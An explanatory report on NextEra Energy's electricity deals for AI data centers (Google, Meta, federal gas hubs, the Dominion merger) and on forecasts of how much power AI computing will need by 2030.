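# What NextEra Energy's AI data center deals reveal about energy limits on AI scaling

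## What NextEra has agreed to build for AI data centers

NextEra Energy, based in Juno Beach, Florida, is the largest electric power company in North America. Since October 2025 it has announced several agreements to supply electricity to data centers where companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI). Google and Meta are its best-known customers for this power, and Japan and South Korea have agreed to invest in some of the largest plants.

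The agreements bear on how far electricity limits the growth of AI computing in the United States. People who discuss this question tend to merge three claims: that AI needs much more power than it uses now, that new power arrives later than data centers want it, and that power sets a limit on AI that more chips or more money could not raise. A signed contract for electricity is good evidence that somebody expects to need it, but much weaker evidence of delay, and weaker still of a fixed limit. Even as evidence of need, its value depends on what the parties have signed.

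### Power, energy and contracts

A gigawatt (GW) is a rate of energy flow equal to one billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts (MW). A very large AI data center draws about one gigawatt, which is also what a medium-sized city of 750,000 homes needs, according to *NextEra teams with Google, Exxon in massive AI build-out* (Marshall, 2025). A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy. Drawing one gigawatt continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours, uses 8.76 TWh.

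Power plants are also rated in gigawatts, but the rating is their maximum output. A plant's capacity factor is its average output divided by that maximum. A reactor runs near its maximum for months at a time, while a solar farm produces nothing at night and little in the early morning, so a reactor can deliver three times as much energy as a solar farm with the same rating.

Hyperscalers, companies such as Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon that run very large cloud data centers, often buy electricity through power purchase agreements (PPAs), which are long-term contracts for a plant's output. The buyer often signs before the plant is built, and the developer uses the promised revenue to raise money for construction.

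NextEra has two main businesses. Florida Power & Light is a regulated utility, so state officials approve its prices. It serves about 12 million people (NextEra Energy, 2026). NextEra Energy Resources builds plants across the country and sells their output under contract. Most of the data center deals belong to NextEra Energy Resources, which had about 33 GW in operation at the end of 2024.

### Operating and contracted power

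The firmest commitments are those where a plant already runs or a buyer has signed for its output. In December 2025, NextEra Energy (2025) reported that it had approximately 3.5 GW "in operation or contracted" with Google. The company did not say how much of this capacity was already producing electricity.

The best-documented part of NextEra's business with Google is the Duane Arnold Energy Center, Iowa's only nuclear plant. S&P Global (2025) reported that the plant entered service in 1975 and shut in August 2020, a few months before its planned retirement. In October 2025 Google agreed to buy power from the 615 MW reactor for 25 years. The reactor should run again by 2029, according to CUNY (2025), a news site at the City University of New York's journalism school. NextEra executives declined at the time to discuss the restart's cost. Some indication of the cost came in September 2026,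 when the federal government closed a loan of up to $1.9 billion for the restart, according to NextEra Energy's *U.S. Department of Energy Closes Up to $1.9 Billion Loan* (2026).

John Ketchum, NextEra's chief executive, told investors that Google was paying for the plant so that Iowa customers would not have to. The formal promise is a little narrower. Inspectioneering (2025), a trade publication, reported that Iowa customers will bear none of the costs associated with the power Google buys. The two companies also agreed to explore building new reactors, but did not commit to building any.

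Meta's contracts are newer and mostly solar. NextEra Energy (2025) announced 13 agreements for about 2.5 GW, including 11 PPAs and two battery storage contracts. Nine solar projects provide 2.1 GW across three grid regions that cover Texas and much of the middle of the country. The rest, 190 MW of solar and 168 MW of batteries, is in New Mexico. NextEra expects all of it to start up between 2026 and 2028, adding to the nearly 500 MW that already operates under earlier agreements with Meta.

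These deals are sizable, but they are part of a larger business. NextEra's backlog of renewable and storage projects had reached about 36.7 GW by the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *NextEra Energy Q3 2026* (2026). That figure does not separate data centers from other buyers.

### What Meta's solar farms would produce

The 2.5 GW of supply that Meta has bought is far from enough to run two and a half data centers of 1 GW each, as a short calculation shows.

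The solar part of the deal is 2.1 GW plus 0.19 GW, or 2.29 GW. For a capacity factor, take Lucy Solar, a 350 MW farm under construction in Concho County, Texas. pv magazine USA (2026) reported that it should generate 926 gigawatt-hours a year (a gigawatt-hour is a thousandth of a terawatt-hour). Running flat out all year, the farm would produce 0.35 × 8,760 = 3,066 gigawatt-hours. Its expected capacity factor is therefore 926 / 3,066, or about 30 percent. Applied to Meta's farms:

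- average output: 2.29 GW × 0.30 ≈ 0.69 GW
- energy per year: 0.69 GW × 8.76 ≈ 6 TWh

This estimate applies the figure from one sunny Texas site to eleven projects, some of them in cloudier places. If the projects ran at 25 percent of capacity, their average output would fall to 0.57 GW. Duane Arnold's single reactor would average 0.55 GW if it ran at 90 percent of its maximum. Meta's solar contracts have almost four times the capacity of the Iowa plant but would deliver roughly the same energy, or perhaps a quarter more.

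The contracts also could not power a 0.69 GW data center continuously. The solar farms might produce more than 2 GW at noon on a clear day but would produce nothing at midnight, while an AI data center draws power around the clock. Meeting that steady load through twelve hours of darkness would take about 8 gigawatt-hours of storage. The New Mexico batteries can deliver at most 0.168 GW, about a quarter of the load, and serve only one of the four grids involved.

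The 0.69 GW figure also doesn't limit how large Meta's data centers can be, since it measures only the consumption that these particular contracts can offset. Meta's stated target is to match its operations with 100 percent clean energy, which means buying as much clean energy as it consumes over some period, usually a year, wherever and whenever the farms produce it. A Meta data center of any size can run on ordinary grid power in the meantime, and Meta can sign with other developers to match the rest of its consumption.

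### Power for the grid and power for one campus

A PPA of this kind adds a plant to the grid. The data center, which may be hundreds of miles away, takes its electricity from its local utility like any other customer. The contract determines who pays for the new plant and who may claim its output, but the rest of the grid has to keep the data center running hour by hour. Google's two latest PPAs in Oklahoma, for 600 MW, also add capacity to the state's grid. A solar PPA of any size does little to help when the grid is short of power on a winter evening.

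A plant built for one campus has to meet that campus's load on its own, even when a turbine breaks down. The clearest case is in Paducah, Kentucky, where the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced in July 2026 that NextEra, the investment company Brookfield and three local power suppliers would redevelop part of a former uranium enrichment site. Brookfield described a $100 billion campus, to be completed in 2032, with up to 1.8 GW of utility capacity and more than 1.2 GW of computing. The partners would build up to 4.6 GW of power resources specifically for the campus, and the project would pay for them.

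NextEra would build 4.6 GW of capacity for the 1.8 GW Paducah campus, which BIC Magazine breaks down into 2 GW of gas-fired plants and 2.6 GW of batteries. Batteries only store energy generated elsewhere, so the sustained supply would come from the gas plants, whose 2 GW is slightly more than the campus could draw. The batteries presumably cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand. Paducah's 4.6 GW is hard to compare with Meta's 2.5 GW because more than half of it is batteries, while Meta's is mostly solar.

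NextEra markets much of this work as "bring your own generation", an arrangement in which the data center company pays for new supply to match its demand. The term can describe a plant that serves the grid or one that serves a single campus. Ketchum told investors that the arrangement could take various forms, including PPAs, and his main example was Duane Arnold, whose restart adds capacity to the whole region. In every form, the data center company pays. Who pays has also become a political issue, and in July 2026 NextEra signed the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, under which large users are supposed to cover the cost of the power they need.

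### Projects under development

NextEra plans generation and data centers together at sites it calls "data center hubs" (more recently "energy hubs"). These projects are less firm than its contracts with Google and Meta, and some are firmer than others.

Google and NextEra said in December 2025 that they were developing their first three joint campuses, each on the scale of a gigawatt, and looking for more sites. Google is the confirmed customer, but Marshall noted that the companies had not released locations or financial details.

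NextEra and ExxonMobil have secured 2,500 acres in the Southeast for a 1.2 GW gas plant with carbon capture, which separates carbon dioxide from the exhaust so that a pipeline can carry it to storage. Exxon already has a pipeline network nearby. As of December 2025, the project had no hyperscaler to buy the power, and the partners planned to look for one. In North Dakota, NextEra and Basin Electric Power Cooperative signed a memorandum of understanding to explore a 1.45 GW gas plant. The American Nuclear Society's *NextEra expands data center plans* described that plant as the foundation for a multi-gigawatt campus. The partners had asked the regional grid operator to study the project's grid connection, an early step.

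The largest of the December plans was with Comstock Resources, a gas producer, for up to 8 GW of gas plants and storage in central Texas. NextEra said it was negotiating with a "major hyperscaler" for the power. Three months later, President Trump approved two gas hubs, in Texas and Pennsylvania, as part of Japan's commitment to invest $550 billion in the United States. RTTNews' *NextEra Energy Secures Approval For 10GW Of Gas Projects* identified the Texas hub as the Comstock project, so it should be counted only once in NextEra's planned capacity. Utility Dive reported 5.2 GW in Anderson County, Texas, at a cost of $16 billion, and 4.3 GW in southwest Pennsylvania, at $17 billion. Together they come to 9.5 GW, which the company describes as "up to 10".

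NextEra would develop and operate these two hubs, but the United States and Japan would jointly own them (Reuters, *NextEra secures land in Texas for giant gas plant*, 2026). In August 2026 the parties signed definitive agreements that released a first $3.3 billion, a tenth of the expected cost. The money goes to selecting construction contractors and to down payments on turbines and other equipment with long delivery times. NextEra expects the first units as early as the end of 2028 and completion in 2032, but the projects still need permits.

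*NextEra Energy secures $5.7B to support federal energy 'hub' projects* (Penrod, 2026) reported that by October the company had definitive agreements for a third federal hub and a total of $5.7 billion in initial funding. Jennifer L (2026), in *NextEra Energy Secures $5.7B for Federal Gas Hubs Serving AI Demand*, put the three hubs at 16.5 GW combined, which leaves about 6.5 GW for the third. The third hub is almost certainly Project Star, a $22.3 billion project in Encinal, Texas, with South Korean investment, which was announced three weeks earlier in NextEra Energy's *The United States Department of Commerce and the Government of the Republic* (2026). NextEra's partners are the property developer Related Companies and the gas producer Lewis Energy Group. The gas plant would power data centers directly, according to Ardary (2026), in *South Texas to get $22B power project tied to data center*.

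### Which projects have a customer

Funding and customers turn out to be quite separate things. The table runs roughly from the firmest commitment to the least firm.

| Project | Size | Stage | AI company named as customer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google portfolio, including Duane Arnold | about 3.5 GW | operating or contracted | Google |
| Meta solar and storage | about 2.5 GW | contracted, start-up 2026 to 2028 | Meta |
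| Texas hub (with Comstock) | 5.2 GW gas | first funding released, permits pending | none; talks with an unnamed hyperscaler in December 2025 |
| Pennsylvania hub | 4.3 GW gas | first funding released, permits pending | none |
| Project Star, Texas | about 6.5 GW gas | definitive agreement, if it is the third federal hub | none among the announced partners |
| Paducah, Kentucky | 2 GW gas, 2.6 GW batteries | partnership announced | none among the partners; Brookfield would own the campus |
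| First three Google campuses | about 1 GW or more each | in development, sites undisclosed | Google |
| ExxonMobil plant, Southeast | 1.2 GW gas with carbon capture | land secured | none as of December 2025 |
| Basin Electric plant, North Dakota | 1.45 GW gas | memorandum of understanding | none as of December 2025 |

The biggest plants are the ones without a named AI customer. When NextEra announced the funding for the Texas and Pennsylvania hubs, it mentioned "large-load customers" but named none. The company may well have signed or nearly signed customers it hasn't disclosed, since hyperscalers often want secrecy while they buy land. But the public record shows two governments paying deposits on turbines in the expectation that data centers will come, and no AI company bound to take the output. This is a good reason to count the 16.5 GW separately from the 6 GW that Google and Meta have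 contracted for or already use, apart from general doubts about how many announced projects get built.

### The targets

The company's goals are the least firm of all. In December 2025 NextEra set a target of 15 GW of new generation for data center hubs by 2035. Ketchum called the target "fairly conservative" and said it could double to 30 GW. NextEra had identified 20 possible hubs at that point and thought the number could reach 40 by the end of 2026. In October 2026 Ketchum described a pipeline of 30 to 40. A hub in the pipeline is a site under discussion, so the count is weak evidence of how many will get a power plant.

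The federal hubs have made the target harder to interpret. If the partners build all three in full, their 16.5 GW would exceed the 15 GW goal for 2035, and Ketchum's description of that goal as "conservative" would look fair. But the United States and Japan would own the Texas and Pennsylvania plants, and it is not obvious that plants NextEra only develops and operates belong in the same total as plants it pays for and owns. Until the company decides which plants count, the move from 15 toward 30 GW is better read as an ambition than as a measure of new demand.

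### The Dominion merger

NextEra is also trying to acquire Dominion Energy, the utility for much of Virginia, which serves the world's largest collection of data centers. In July 2026, Dominion told investors that its pipeline of potential data center customers had reached 53.8 GW. Storrow (2026) pointed out in *Dominion touts data center boom as NextEra merger faces growing scrutiny* that the utility's all-time peak, for all its customers together, is 25 GW. Only part of the pipeline will become actual load, but even a modest share would substantially increase the demand Dominion has to meet.

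NextEra's proposed all-stock merger with Dominion is worth $67 billion and would create the largest regulated utility in the world, according to Heckt (2026), *Public hearings for the NextEra-Dominion merger have begun*. NextEra's shareholders would own 74.5 percent of the combined company. The merger would also change how NextEra deals with data centers. At a hub, NextEra can negotiate a price with one customer and build for that customer alone. A regulated utility in Virginia serves households and data centers from the same system, and state officials decide how to divide the cost between them.

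Much of the opposition to the merger concerns household bills. In October 2026 the staff of the Virginia State Corporation Commission, the state's utility regulator, recommended that the commission deny the merger as proposed, and Governor Abigail Spanberger demanded a six-year freeze on rates. Ketchum responded that he looked forward to "prosecuting this case", according to Marcellus Drilling News' *NextEra 3Q* (2026). The companies have since offered each household a credit of about $10 a month for four years, about $480 in total, along with five years of job protection for Dominion's employees and up to $200 million for workforce programs and home weatherization. All Virginia News' *Packed SCC hearing draws public comment on proposed $67B Dominion–NextEra merger* (2026) reported these terms and described nearly three hours of public testimony, for and against, in an overflowing room in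 Richmond.

Locke (2026), in *Dominion-NextEra merger hearings begin as parties debate benefits for Virginia customers*, reported that the formal evidentiary hearing opened on November 17 with the two sides disputing what Virginia customers would gain. DiGangi (2026), in *NextEra-Dominion merger hearings kick off with focus on scope*, reported that Joe Reid, a lawyer for the two companies, argued that this case was "simply not the one to litigate the cost of service" or whether data centers pay their fair share. His argument has a procedural logic, since regulators set rates in separate proceedings. It is also convenient for the companies, because the growth in data center load is the main reason the merger is attractive to them.

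As of December 2, 2026, the commission was still reviewing the deal (The Connection, *State Regulators Weigh Dominion-NextEra Deal*, 2026). It has until January 11, 2027, to decide. Shareholders of both companies approved the merger in September. North Carolina, South Carolina and federal regulators are still conducting their own reviews, and NextEra expects to close in the second half of 2027 if all of them approve.

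## How growth in AI computing becomes demand for gigawatts

NextEra's plans, from the federal gas hubs to the Dominion merger, only make sense if data centers will need far more power than they use today. The main reason to expect this is that AI developers keep using more computation. The amount used to train the largest models has grown about fourfold a year since 2018. The power needed to train them has grown more slowly but has still more than doubled each year.

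### From computation to power

Developers count training computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A chip performs a certain number of operations per joule of energy, so the amount of computation determines how much energy a training run needs. The length of the run then determines how quickly the data center has to supply it:

power ≈ computation / (hardware efficiency × training time)

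Meta, for example, trained its language model Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Nvidia rates the chip at 700 watts, but servers, networking and cooling bring the peak demand to about 1,700 watts per chip. The run therefore needed 16,000 × 1,700 watts, or about 27 MW. Even at full power throughout, it would have used only 47 gigawatt-hours, about a twentieth of what the Lucy Solar farm in Texas should generate in a year. If Meta had taken 144 days, it could have used half as many chips and half the power, for the same energy.

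The relation also applies to growth rates. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by Epoch AI and the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, gives an example in which computation grows by a factor of 4 each year, training time by 1.26 and hardware efficiency by 1.4. Power then grows by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3, each year. The observed factor since 2018 is 2.2 a year.

This formula describes how computation translates into power, but it can mislead as a forecast. It takes the amount of computation developers want as given, when that amount depends on money and expected returns. A more efficient chip lowers the power needed for a given run, but the developer may respond by training a bigger model. The same can happen with better algorithms. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, matched or beat Llama 3.1 405B on benchmarks with about a tenth of the computation and roughly 3 MW of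 power. Demand for power would have plummeted if developers had settled for that level of ability. Instead, as EPRI noted, every US hyperscaler announced substantially higher AI investment for 2025 after DeepSeek's next model came out.

### Epoch AI's 2024 forecast

In August 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. On that trend, the largest run in 2030 would use about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 5,000 times as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI expected three savings to hold down the power:

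- better chips: 4 times less power for the same computation
- lower precision (storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16): 2 times less
- longer training: 3 times less

Together these give a 24-fold saving. The run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's (5,000 / 24), or roughly 6 GW. The estimate is quite sensitive to the savings. If runs stayed at 72 days instead of stretching to seven months, the run would need 17 GW.

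Epoch AI then estimated how much power one developer could get. For a single campus, it settled on 1 to 5 GW by 2030. The low end was Amazon's 960 MW contract with a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the high end was a 5 GW campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly considering. For a run spread over many campuses, the central estimate took several steps:

1. US data centers of all kinds had about 40 GW of capacity. At 15 percent growth a year, they would have about 90 GW by 2030.
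2. Data centers doing other work would take about 60 GW of this, leaving 30 GW for AI, ten times what AI had at the end of 2023.
3. The best-supplied company might hold a third of the AI capacity and devote 80 percent of its share to one run, or about 26 percent of the total.
4. 26 percent of 30 GW is about 8 GW.

The full range, 2 to 45 GW, was so wide partly because step 2 subtracts one large number from another. With growth of 10 percent instead of 15, total capacity would reach only 71 GW, leaving 11 GW for AI instead of 30. Growth of 20 percent would leave almost 60 GW.

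Epoch AI made similar estimates for three other possible limits: chip production, training data, and the unavoidable delays as signals pass between chips. Its ranges for the largest feasible run in 2030 were:

| Limit | Largest training run by 2030 (FLOP) |
| --- | --- |
| Power, across many sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
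| Signal delays | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI expected fourfold growth to remain feasible through 2030, because continuing the trend would require 6 GW and its central estimate of supply was 8 GW. It also concluded that power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chips. People often cite this ranking as evidence that electricity limits AI, which makes the forecast sound more pessimistic than it was.

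The ranking also depends a good deal on Epoch AI's assumption that power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting. Epoch AI made this assumption, which it called conservative, because it could not tell how much faster a determined effort could expand supply. It also thought power might be "more malleable" than chip production, since the energy industry is less concentrated and had managed expansions on the order of 100 GW before, given three to five years of planning. The power limit in the table is therefore closer to a forecast of what utilities would build anyway than to an estimate of the most they could build.

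### Growth since the forecast

AI's total power demand has grown faster than the 2024 calculation implied. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that all the AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 would need about 30 GW. It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. If half of that was in the United States, the share EPRI assumed, the country had about 15 GW. The 2024 forecast implied only 6 or 7 GW by then, assuming smooth growth from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to 30 GW in 2030. The 3 GW leaves out cooling, and Epoch's 30 GW includes chips that buyers may not have plugged in yet. These differences probably explain some of the gap but not all of it.

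The 30 GW figure also assumes that every chip runs at full power. In a separate count based on satellite images, permits and company disclosures, Epoch AI found 99 large AI data centers with 20.4 GW of capacity in late November 2026. These sites typically average 60 to 80 percent of their capacity, or 12 to 16 GW. Over a year, that would be roughly 110 to 140 TWh.

Individual sites have grown quickly too. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the power capacity of the largest AI data center had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, from 237 MW at a Google site in Nebraska to about 950 MW at Colossus 2, a Memphis data center owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. These figures are for IT power, which excludes cooling and other overhead. By late November Colossus 2 had reached 1,246 MW, so the whole facility may need 1.5 GW or more.

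The record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. It has therefore grown by a factor of 3.3 a year, compared with 2.3 for power, which implies that computing per watt improved by a little over 40 percent a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a figure close to this, 40 percent, for AI hardware. The relation between computation and power therefore seems to hold for whole data centers as well as training runs.

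Growth shows some sign of slowing. The three record-setting sites that Epoch AI expects in 2028 would each have about half the power that the trend predicts. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, at 2.26 GW in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A shortage of large grid connections could explain the shortfall, but so could companies spreading their chips over more sites, or construction schedules that later speed up. The trend is based on only six past records, so Epoch AI's uncertainty about whether growth would slow seems justified.

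### One training run and all AI use

The largest training run uses only part of the AI industry's power, and confusing the two causes much of the misunderstanding about AI's power needs. Several companies train large models at once, and they also run experiments and answer users' requests (inference). Epoch AI put the split in 2025 at roughly equal parts training, experiments and inference. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reported that AI companies use many times as much computation on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs.

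Training and inference are hard for the grid to supply for different reasons. A training run needs many chips that constantly exchange data, so developers have preferred to put them in one place. Inference can run almost anywhere because each request is separate. A large site keeps drawing power after a training run ends, because the chips are too expensive to leave idle and the owner moves them to other work.

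Forecasts for the two quantities have also moved very differently:

| Forecast | Largest single run in 2030 | All US AI data centers in 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI, August 2024 | 6 GW on trend, 8 GW available | about 30 GW |
| EPRI, August 2025 | 4 to 16 GW | over 50 GW |
| Ostrovsky, July 2026 | 10 GW | 100 GW |

The estimate for a single training run has stayed in roughly the same range, while the estimate for the country has more than tripled in two years. Part of that increase comes from a change of method. The earlier figure of 30 GW was the power that would be left for AI if utilities expanded as planned, while the later figures come from extending trends in AI itself.

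EPRI projected total US capacity in 2030 from a base of 5 GW in 2025. The total reached 60 GW if the number of installed chips kept growing at its recent rate, and 70 GW if chip production expanded aggressively. It reached 50 GW if spending by hyperscalers kept growing 40 percent a year, and 30 GW under a much more cautious forecast of 5 percent. EPRI expected the power needed for a single training run to grow slightly faster than before, because runs could not keep getting longer. A run of more than about 15 months would be overtaken by one that started later on better chips. EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply the power, and said it was unclear whether 10 GW runs would be feasible by 2030.

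Ostrovsky's 100 GW figure also assumes that the trend continues. To reach it from 15 GW at the end of 2025, US capacity would need to grow about 46 percent a year, well short of doubling annually. Still, 100 GW would be a very large load, given that all of US industry used an average of 120 GW in 2025.

### Splitting a training run between sites

A 10 GW training run would need more power than the largest US power plant, which can produce about 7 GW. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, published in October 2025, examined whether a developer could split such a run among many smaller sites. Its model has 23 sites, each next to an existing gas plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity. A 4,800-kilometer fiber optic network would link them across the eastern United States.

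Each site would hold a full copy of the model. For every training step, the developer would divide a batch of data among the sites, and each site would calculate how its portion should change the model. The sites would then exchange and combine these results and update their copies before the next step. Google already trains models across nearby data center buildings this way.

In Epoch AI's example, exchanging results between data centers would add at most five days to a 100-day training run. The run has about 1.8 million steps, so each step takes just under 5 seconds. Light crosses the network in 24 milliseconds. Transmitting the results takes longer, but with very high-capacity links the whole exchange would take about 220 milliseconds. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers.

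The weakest part of the calculation is probably the batch size. Epoch AI assumed that each step could usefully process 1.1 billion tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads), a figure extrapolated from much smaller experiments. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With batches that small, each step would last only about a quarter of a second, and the travel time of light would add about 9 percent to the run, not counting transmission time. That delay would be manageable, but the developer would need far more network capacity to keep the total delay small.

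A long network can also fail in more places, and the developer would need permits in many states. Epoch AI acknowledged that these particular gas plants were unlikely to be available, and used them only to suggest how much power might exist nearby. They have spare capacity because the grid keeps them for the hours of highest demand, and a heat wave could require many of them at once. For these reasons, Epoch AI expected companies to fill the largest single sites they could get before splitting a training run across several.

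Still, the study considerably weakens the argument that the size of the largest campus limits the size of the largest model. If no utility can offer 10 GW in one place, a developer can look for 500 MW in twenty places. It needs 10 GW in total either way, so a nationwide shortage would hold it back just as much.

### The search for a 5 GW site

Both of Epoch AI's studies cited NextEra's chief executive, John Ketchum, on how hard it is to find a large site. In June 2024 he told Bloomberg that technology companies had asked NextEra for sites that could take 5 GW, the demand of the city of Miami. EnergyNow's *Tech Firms Ask NextEra for Enough Electricity to Power Entire Cities* (2024) reported him saying that finding one would take some work, although some places could fit 1 GW.

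By April 2026, NextEra was focusing on hubs of 2 to 5 GW, according to Energy Central's *NextEra contracted 4 GW of new generation projects in Q1*, and Ketchum said projects of 200 to 300 MW no longer "get it done" for the largest customers. In McKinsey's *‘A technology company that delivers electricity’*, he described campuses that could start at 1,000 acres and grow to 5,000, at about 1 GW per 1,000 acres.

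The main change was in the plan for supplying such a site. In 2024 Ketchum imagined wind, solar, batteries and a grid connection, and dismissed gas as costing twice as much, but the federal hubs rely on gas. Customers and governments now seem willing to build a large power plant for a site instead of looking for a place where the grid has 5 GW to spare.

That does not make the 2024 remark wrong, because the 5.2 GW Texas hub is not due for completion until 2032. The upper end of Epoch AI's range for one campus in 2030 still looks about right, and the largest AI data center now running is about a third of that size.

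## How demand forecasts are made, and whether they are inflated

NextEra's largest gas hubs will not be complete until 2032, so the company is building for demand that nobody can measure yet. Forecasters estimate that demand by counting the chips that manufacturers expect to ship, counting the data centers that developers are building or planning, or adding up customers' requests for grid connections. The first two methods produce broadly similar estimates for 2030, with data centers using between 9 and 17 percent of US electricity, up from less than 5 percent in 2024. The third produces far larger totals, but most of the projects included in them will probably never be built.

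### Counting chips

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California, publishes the best-documented forecast of the first kind. Its December 2024 report projected that data centers would use 6.7 to 12.0 percent of US electricity in 2028. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, updated the model in June 2026 and extended it to 2030. The calculation has five steps:

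1. **Shipments.** The model starts with market researchers' figures for servers and AI chips. Shipments of AI chips rise from just over 7 million in 2024 to 19 million in 2030.
2. **Lifetime.** AI servers run for five years. The number in use is last year's number, plus new shipments, minus the servers that shipped five years earlier.
3. **Power draw.** Manufacturers publish each server's maximum power. An idle AI server draws about 20 percent of that.
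4. **Utilization.** Servers that train models work at 80 percent of their capacity on average. Servers that answer users' requests reach only 20 percent in 2030, because owners install enough of them for the busiest hours.
5. **Overhead.** Cooling and power losses add to the total. In 2030 the average data center uses 1.36 times as much energy as its computing equipment, and the average AI site about 1.14 times.

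The result is 192 TWh in 2024, or 4.7 percent of US electricity, rising to 464 TWh in 2028 and 649 TWh in 2030. The 2030 figure is 11.8 percent of US electricity and equals an average draw of 74 GW.

The third and fourth steps matter most. A server's average power is

utilization × working power + (1 − utilization) × idle power

Take a server that draws 10 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. At 20 percent utilization it averages 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6 kilowatts. If idle power is really 3 kilowatts and utilization 30 percent, the same machine averages 5.1 kilowatts, or 42 percent more. Smith and colleagues tested this change along with several others:

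| Change to the main estimate | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 649 | |
| 15 percent fewer AI chips | 578 | −11% |
| 15 percent more custom AI chips, such as Google's | 664 | +2% |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 | −9% |
| Higher idle power and utilization when answering requests | 782 | +21% |
| All the low assumptions together | 521 | −20% |
| All the high assumptions together | 843 | +30% |

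The most influential assumptions are also among the least certain. The 2024 report put utilization for answering requests at 40 percent. The laboratory cut this sharply after industry experts said it was much too high, but still has no measurements to confirm the new figure. Some experts suggested that idle power was 50 percent of the maximum, while a hardware architect at a large chip company agreed with 20 percent.

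This uncertainty affects the amount of energy more than the size of the grid connections. A data center with busier servers uses more of its connection but doesn't need a larger one. Smith and colleagues estimate that data centers use about half of their connection capacity on average, so an average draw of 74 GW requires 148 GW of connections.

A few choices probably push the estimate up. For example, the model assigns every custom AI chip in the world to the United States, although Google runs some of its own abroad. The percentage, however, could be too low, because it relies on an outside forecast that all other electricity use will grow 24 percent in six years. If other use did not grow at all, the same 649 TWh would be about 14 percent of the total.

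The model also leaves out limits on grid power, so 649 TWh is an estimate of what data centers would use if the grid could power every chip shipped. The shipment figures do reflect limits on chip production, which the market researchers behind them think are what currently holds back sales.

### Counting projects

EPRI starts from buildings instead. It sorts data center projects by how far along they are and assumes that some share of each group will be running by 2030. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives three scenarios:

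| Scenario | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity, 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | most | 25% | none | 9% |
| Medium | all | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | all | all | 30% | 17% |

The energy range is roughly 380 to 790 TWh. *Powering Intelligence* notes that this range includes cryptocurrency mining, which Berkeley's estimate excludes.

These projections are about 60 percent higher than EPRI's 2024 scenarios. Energy Central reported that the 2024 study's "Higher-Growth" scenario reached 403 TWh in 2030, so today's low case is almost as high as an aggressive case from two years ago. EPRI attributes the increase mainly to a surge in announced projects and construction over 18 months.

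The completion rates are assumptions, and demand in 2030 is twice as high under the highest set as under the lowest. The low scenario is the most informative of the three because it depends little on plans. Even if developers finish most, but not all, of what they have started and only a quarter of their advanced projects, data centers will use about twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024.

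EPRI's projections through 2028 agree fairly well with Berkeley's December 2024 range. This is reassuring, but less so than if the forecasts were independent, because the same few hyperscalers order most of the chips and commission many of the buildings. If those companies cut their spending, both forecasts would be too high. In early 2025, the International Energy Agency used a method much like Berkeley's and projected only about 430 TWh for 2030. Smith and colleagues take the gap as a sign of how sensitive these forecasts are to assumptions about chip shipments.

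### Adding up requests

Utilities have to plan for customers who ask for power, so their forecasts often begin with large-load requests. In Texas, where the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs most of the grid, these requests rose from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. By August 2026 they had reached an estimated 474 GW, according to *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (Walton, 2026). ERCOT's record demand, as of early 2025, was 85.5 GW.

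These totals overstate future demand for several reasons. A company that wants one data center may apply in several places and build wherever it can get power first. Energy Central's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* describes many Texas requests as "phantom" loads of this kind. Other applicants are at an early stage and may never find a tenant or financing. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* points out that the size of the total can hide how immature many projects are. Even a serious applicant usually asks for the most its site could need, plus a margin. If data centers use half of their connection capacity on average, 1 GW of genuine requests becomes 0.5 GW of average demand.

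Chip supply limits how much of the requested capacity data centers can use. In June 2026, data centers accounted for almost 90 percent of the 438 GW of requests in Texas, or about 390 GW (Walton, 2026, *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process*). The Berkeley model, which starts from the chips that manufacturers expect to ship, implies 148 GW of connections for the whole country in 2030. The comparison is inexact because some Texas projects would open after 2030, but there will not be nearly enough chips to fill all the proposed data centers on schedule.

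The size of individual projects supports the same conclusion. When the Texas total had just passed 200 GW, 80 of the projects were for more than 1 GW each, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. About a year later, the largest operating AI data center had only recently reached that size.

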